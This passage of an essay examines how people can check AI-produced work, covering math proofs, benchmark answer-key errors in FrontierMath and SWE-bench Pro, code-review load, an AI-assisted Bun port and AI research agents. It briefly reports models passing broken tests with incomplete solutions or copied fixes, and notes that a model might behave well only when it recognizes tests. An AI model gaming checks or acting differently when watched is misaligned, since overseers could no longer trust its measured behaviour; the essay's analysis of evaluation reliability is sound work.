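The number of failed attempts also affects how far to trust the results without Lean proofs, because even a reviewer who is rarely fooled can approve many wrong proofs when most attempts fail. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Suppose each group of results solves one problem, and the model produced a plausible but wrong proof for each of the other 3,600 or so. If a reviewer mistakenly approved just 1% of the wrong proofs, about 36 would end up in the release, nearly one for every ten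 correct results.

A correct proof also doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one AI agent responding to one prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. An advisory group on AI and mathematics had recommended publishing prompts and computing costs, but Engadget reports that OpenAI left out the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. People can use a theorem without this information, but they need it to judge how far the model is ahead of human mathematicians.

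Reviewers also get extra work from outside OpenAI. *AI in math*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. One way to limit the reading is to choose problems that suit automatic checks. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems that includes a problem only if a computer can verify a solution. This works well as a test of AI systems, but many problems that mathematicians care about don't meet the condition.

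### Errors in the answer key

An automatic check is only as reliable as the answer key or tests behind it. FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known benchmark, consists of hundreds of very difficult problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, so nobody has to read the model's reasoning.

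In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right, but wanted people to review the problems thoroughly before it published new scores. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes.

| Problems | Original number | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
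|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Some errors were in the questions themselves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem, separate from the scored set, that was worded incorrectly and that several models had answered correctly as written. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), scores rose after the June correction but the models' rankings stayed much the same, so the errors had made all the models look weaker than they were.

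Better models make errors in an answer key easier to find. Suppose 10 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, and a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the model solves 30% of the problems, it will disagree with 63 of the 90 correct answers and all 10 wrong ones. Only 14% of the disagreements then come from errors in the key, so the author can reasonably assume that the model is usually wrong when the two disagree. If the model solves 95%, it will disagree with only four or five of the correct answers, and about 69% of the disagreements will come from errors in the key.

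The FrontierMath review is encouraging for the kind of AI assistance that Leike proposed, but less so for experts working without it, who had written and vetted these problems and still left errors in two out of five. Comparing an author's answer with the model's can't reveal a mistake that they share.

### Tests that fail good programs and pass bad ones

OpenAI found similar problems in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models make changes to real software. The model reads a description of the change and writes code, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

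An automated filter first looked at the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each of these by running the tests and examining the code. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks to be broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before they looked at the AI analysis, and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

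People and agents mostly found the same kinds of flaw. Some tests required details that the description didn't mention, so they rejected good solutions. Others didn't check everything the description required, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose incomplete checking as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. This flaw may be harder to notice because the program passes and nobody has a reason to complain.

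Models seem to have gained marks from broken tasks as well as lost them. The best pass rate rose in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 worked properly, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted, or guessed an unstated requirement. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories, which is why the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

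Neither the engineers nor the investigator agents examined the other 445 tasks in the same way, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. An AI filter selected the tasks for people to check, so they would probably have missed any broken tasks that the filter missed.

### More code than reviewers can read

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

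By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use made each developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure, and that the rest of the increase came from a general rise across the company. By the end of the period, AI wrote around 90% of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as at the start but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

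| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew by more than the percentages suggest, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the change, the company had about 310 afterwards, so the number without human review would have risen from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, but far more slowly than the total.

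The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo changes already merged into the program, stayed about the same. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But developers can only revert or fix faults they have noticed, so neither figure would reflect an undiscovered security hole or code that will be difficult to change next year. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out hidden problems.

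The reviewers' main problem seems to have been the amount of code. AI-written changes needed no more rounds of revision than other changes of similar size, which suggests that reviewers didn't find them much harder to understand. They took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval, probably because the queue was longer. A company can shorten a queue by hiring more reviewers or by reading only the riskiest changes, but neither would help if the code relied on ideas that none of its reviewers could follow.

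The two problems can also be hard to tell apart. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have understood it fully, or may have had too little time to notice that he didn't understand it.

### A half-million-line port

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, involved even more code at once. With the help of many copies of Claude, he ported 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic owns Bun, that he works there, and that he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5.

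According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude in parallel, and they produced the first version in about two days. They wrote about 11,000 lines an hour, so people couldn't have read all the code as it appeared. Each set of changes went through two adversarial reviews, in which the reviewer tries to find fault with the code.

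The reviews didn't guarantee a working program. At first none of the code compiled, meaning the Rust compiler couldn't translate it into a form the computer could run. The compiler reported about 1,600 errors, which Claude fixed in around 12 hours. Rust's compiler also rejects many kinds of memory error that Zig's allows. Nobody has to understand the program for this to work, but the compiler doesn't check whether the program does what its users want.

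A port is easier to check than new software, since the old version already does what the new one should. Developers can give both versions the same input and compare the results, and tests for the old version often work for the new one. When an AI system writes a new kind of program, there may be nothing to compare it with. Comparing a port with the original also won't reveal mistakes that both versions share.

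Large-scale use then provided an outcome check on the port. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June 2026, and Sumner says startup is 10% faster on Linux but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. The programmer Willison (2026) examined the copy on his computer and found a version number newer than any public release of Bun, which supports Sumner's claim that the port was in use.

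This is good evidence that the port works in everyday use, but weaker evidence about rare failures and security, especially because the main account comes from an employee of the company that makes the model. People could learn this much without having to understand half a million lines of code, because they could use the program and return to the old version if it failed.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

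A compiler can't check research, and there is often no older version to compare it with. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents do open-ended research by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The original papers' authors then graded the AI versions as they would conference submissions.

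The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help, but the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticized the choice of data and experiments, the lack of a new contribution and the writing. One agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

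The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a paper. But it listed the most serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly added caveats, although they needed to start again. A more lenient outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

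Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about concluding from these results that AI systems can already judge research better than they can produce it. This is because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Someone could test this by giving the same AI reviewers the papers that the human authors wrote, without saying which papers were written by humans and which by AI.

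Human reviewers aren't very reliable either. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice run an experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues avoided some of this noise by choosing reviewers who had already spent months on the same question. But those reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach.

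This study provides little evidence about whether people could check research better than their own, because these papers were worse. Checking them carefully still took days of work by experts on each paper's exact question, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two. If a company's agents wrote 100 papers a week and each took a reviewer three days, the company would need 60 full-time reviewers.

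### Research with a score, and without one

In August 2026, Anthropic reported much better results from AI agents that worked on alignment. The agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of language models, such as deceiving users and telling people what they want to hear. Unlike the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, they could measure their progress. Anthropic used the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

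share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. If a model originally behaved honestly in 60% of test cases, the agents' method would raise this to 94% and the humans' to 68%. The agents tested their ideas repeatedly, so some of their advantage may come from the number of attempts.

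To check that the best methods made the model safer and didn't just improve the score, Anthropic tested them on benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen and on Petri, a tool for provoking bad behaviour over a long conversation. It also tried them on models more than four times as large. The methods still worked, and they didn't make the models less capable.

These checks make it much less likely that the agents had only learned to pass one test. But they all measure how a model behaves during tests, so a model that behaved well only because it recognized the tests could also get a high score. The benchmark designers also had to decide what counts as deception, just as someone writing a formal proof has to decide what counts as an even number.

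Carlsmith expects alignment research that aims to improve a number to be the easiest kind to evaluate. Nobody has a comparable score for whether an argument that a system is safe has overlooked something, or whether a new research question is worth pursuing. Developers can measure parts of such work, for example by running the experiments that an argument depends on, but they then have to judge whether the results support its conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers made this kind of judgment when they saw an agent make a sweeping claim based on a few failed attempts.

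Those reviewers were confident partly because they had done the research themselves, which is the kind of experience that Christiano wanted people to keep.
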